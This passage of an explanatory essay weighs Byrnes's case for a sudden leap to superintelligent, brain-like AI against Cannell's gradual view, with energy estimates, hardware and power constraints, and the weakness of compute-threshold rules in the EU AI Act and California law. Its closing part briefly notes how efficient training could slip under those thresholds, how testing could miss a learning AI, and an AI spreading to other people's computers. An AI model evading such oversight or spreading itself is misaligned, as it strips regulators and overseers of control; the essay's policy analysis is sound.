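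He also doesn't predict that general AI will be expensive or far off. He thinks someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less for around $1 million, and then run 1,000 copies on at most a kilowatt each. He expects smooth but very fast change that transforms the world by about 2048, and he rules out an AI that rewrites itself overnight to become a million times more capable.

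### Byrnes's case for a sudden leap

Byrnes agrees that knowledge of the brain is the missing ingredient, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the speed of progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he defends the old idea that an AI running on hardware small enough for a basement could "foom", or go from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months. By superintelligent, he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

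His argument has four premises.

- A fairly simple learning method makes people intelligent, and nobody has found it yet. The cortex repeats much the same circuit throughout, its design fits into a small genome, and that one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.
- Language models lack this method, and no amount of further training will give it to them.
- A machine that had it would need very little hardware, perhaps one gaming GPU to match a person's mind at a person's speed, even for training.
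- Once such a machine does anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence takes 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

He concludes from these that the new kind of AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years, possibly within one training run. This would not require the AI to improve itself. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such an AI.

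The first premise has decent support. Zador's argument about the genome also implies that compact rules can grow a brain. But such rules may be very hard to find, and may need a lot of experience before they produce anything useful. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that none of their simulations has a practical use. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make people a fortune, though he names some, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

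He offers little argument about language models and expects events to decide. His test is whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. No AI had done this when he wrote, and 80,000 Hours noted in 2026 that AI still struggles to run a business. AI's abilities in software and mathematics have grown so fast since then that "never" is hard to defend, but his conclusion would still follow if language models merely turned out to be much slower or more expensive than the alternative.

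Byrnes says his hardware figure is a guess. A good gaming GPU does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. If it ran a mind at human speed, and the mind learned at a human rate, training would take decades. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, because developers would speed up the method and spread the work over many processors. Fitting 30 years of learning into two weeks would take about 800 GPUs, unless the machine also learned from far less experience than a child does. Those GPUs would cost a couple of million dollars and draw a few hundred kilowatts, which any university could manage but most people could not manage at home.

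The argument depends most on its last premise, which also seems the weakest. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player and very little more to get it far beyond. But AlphaZero had exact rules and could play as many games as it needed, whereas a machine that was learning to run a company would have to wait for the real-world results of its decisions. The history of brain-inspired learning rules also counts against the premise, since feedback alignment needed years of further work after its first success. Byrnes could answer that feedback alignment was never the right method. He also thinks that once people understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly.

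Cannell and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether the missing knowledge is one major discovery or many small ones. Cannell thinks deep learning researchers are already gradually rediscovering how the brain works, so each new finding narrows the gap a little. Byrnes thinks they have missed the central part. The brain's energy efficiency isn't evidence for one view over the other, because a brain would run on 20 watts in either case.

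### What fits into one gigawatt

The energy figures do help show what each view would mean in practice. A data centre that draws one gigawatt has enough power for 50 million brain-equivalents at 20 watts each, or 100,000 at 10 kilowatts each. But processors use only about 40% of a typical AI site's power, according to Epoch AI's research summary *AI energy use*, which also puts the total capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The table applies the 40% share to both the one-gigawatt data centre and the 30-gigawatt total.

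| Power per brain-equivalent | 1 GW, all of it for processors | 1 GW, 40% for processors | 30 GW, 40% for processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 50 million | 20 million | 600 million |
| 1 kW (Cannell's upper estimate for GPUs) | 1 million | 400,000 | 12 million |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 40,000 | 1.2 million |

Estimates of how many brains the Memphis site could match vary widely. The site draws nearly a gigawatt, and if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith guesses, its 1.5 million H100s match at most 1.5 million brains. At 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ends of his main range, the limit is 150 million and 15,000 brains. Nobody yet has the software to make this hardware work as a person does. With that software, each brain-equivalent could work day and night, doing as much as three or four people on ordinary hours.

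Going from 10 kilowatts to 20 watts is a 500-fold saving. Chips whose efficiency improved by 40% a year would take more than 18 years to achieve it, and they would reach Ho and colleagues' limit first. Algorithms that improved threefold each year would achieve it in less than six years. The kind of discovery Byrnes expects could do so as soon as operators loaded the new program, because the data centre already exists. The largest danger of a sudden jump therefore comes from new software running on hardware that people have already built for other purposes.

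### Chips, power and demand

A jump that depended on new hardware would be much slower. IBM needed six years from the start of SyNAPSE to TrueNorth, and another nine to NorthPole. Commercial chip companies are quicker, but a new processor still usually takes years to design and months to make. An AI might greatly shorten the design work, but it would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shortages of memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, while there was enough capacity to make the processors themselves. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

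Electricity is the other constraint in 2026. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have struggled to get grid connections and have turned to gas turbines on their own land. This can be quick, as xAI got a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days. If the trend continues, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant can generate only around 7, so developers might have to link several sites. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find the power, because electricity costs little compared with the chips. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, which leaves some slack worldwide, but they are concentrated in a few places.

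More efficient chips have not reduced AI's total power use. Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while their efficiency improves by 40% a year, so the power they need still rises about 1.8-fold. Ostrovsky attributes the growth to larger models and the customers they attract. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026.

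Operators would probably also use a 500-fold energy saving to run more brain-equivalents, rather than leave existing data centres idle. A brain-equivalent that draws 20 watts uses only a fifth of a cent of electricity an hour, and operators would keep adding copies as long as each extra one earned more than that. They might run out of useful work for the copies, or of people to check the results, well before they ran out of power.

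### Rules that rely on large training runs

Several governments use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which AI models to watch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These rules are easy to apply because a run that large needs thousands of processors and a lot of money, so few companies can attempt one and it is hard to hide.

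A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would fall below both thresholds. At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of computing in 30 years, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do that much computing in four weeks. They would draw 0.7 megawatts, an ordinary load for a data centre. If Byrnes is right about the gaming GPU, the amount of computing needed is ten times smaller still.

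Ordinary progress also weakens a fixed threshold, but more slowly. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, it drops tenfold in 20 to 27 months. A model that would have crossed the European threshold could then be matched about two years later by one that stays below it. The rules still catch the most capable models because the computing used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. They suit the way developers build AI now, but would fail without warning if somebody found a method that needed much less computing.

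Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant data centre is and what it is running, because the research he fears consists of people trying out small models and publishing the results. He considers it hopeless to regulate that research. He also thinks campaigns against language models may even help researchers who want to replace those models, since they can present themselves as the campaigners' allies.

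The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. This relies more on testing, which is possible only if somebody knows the model exists. Tests would also be less reliable for a machine that keeps learning, because it could fail at a dangerous task during a test and learn to do it a month later. Large-scale use would remain visible for longer than training, because a million copies using a kilowatt each still need a gigawatt. That helps against a company selling the work of a million copies, but much less against a small group that needs only a few, or an AI that spreads to other people's computers.
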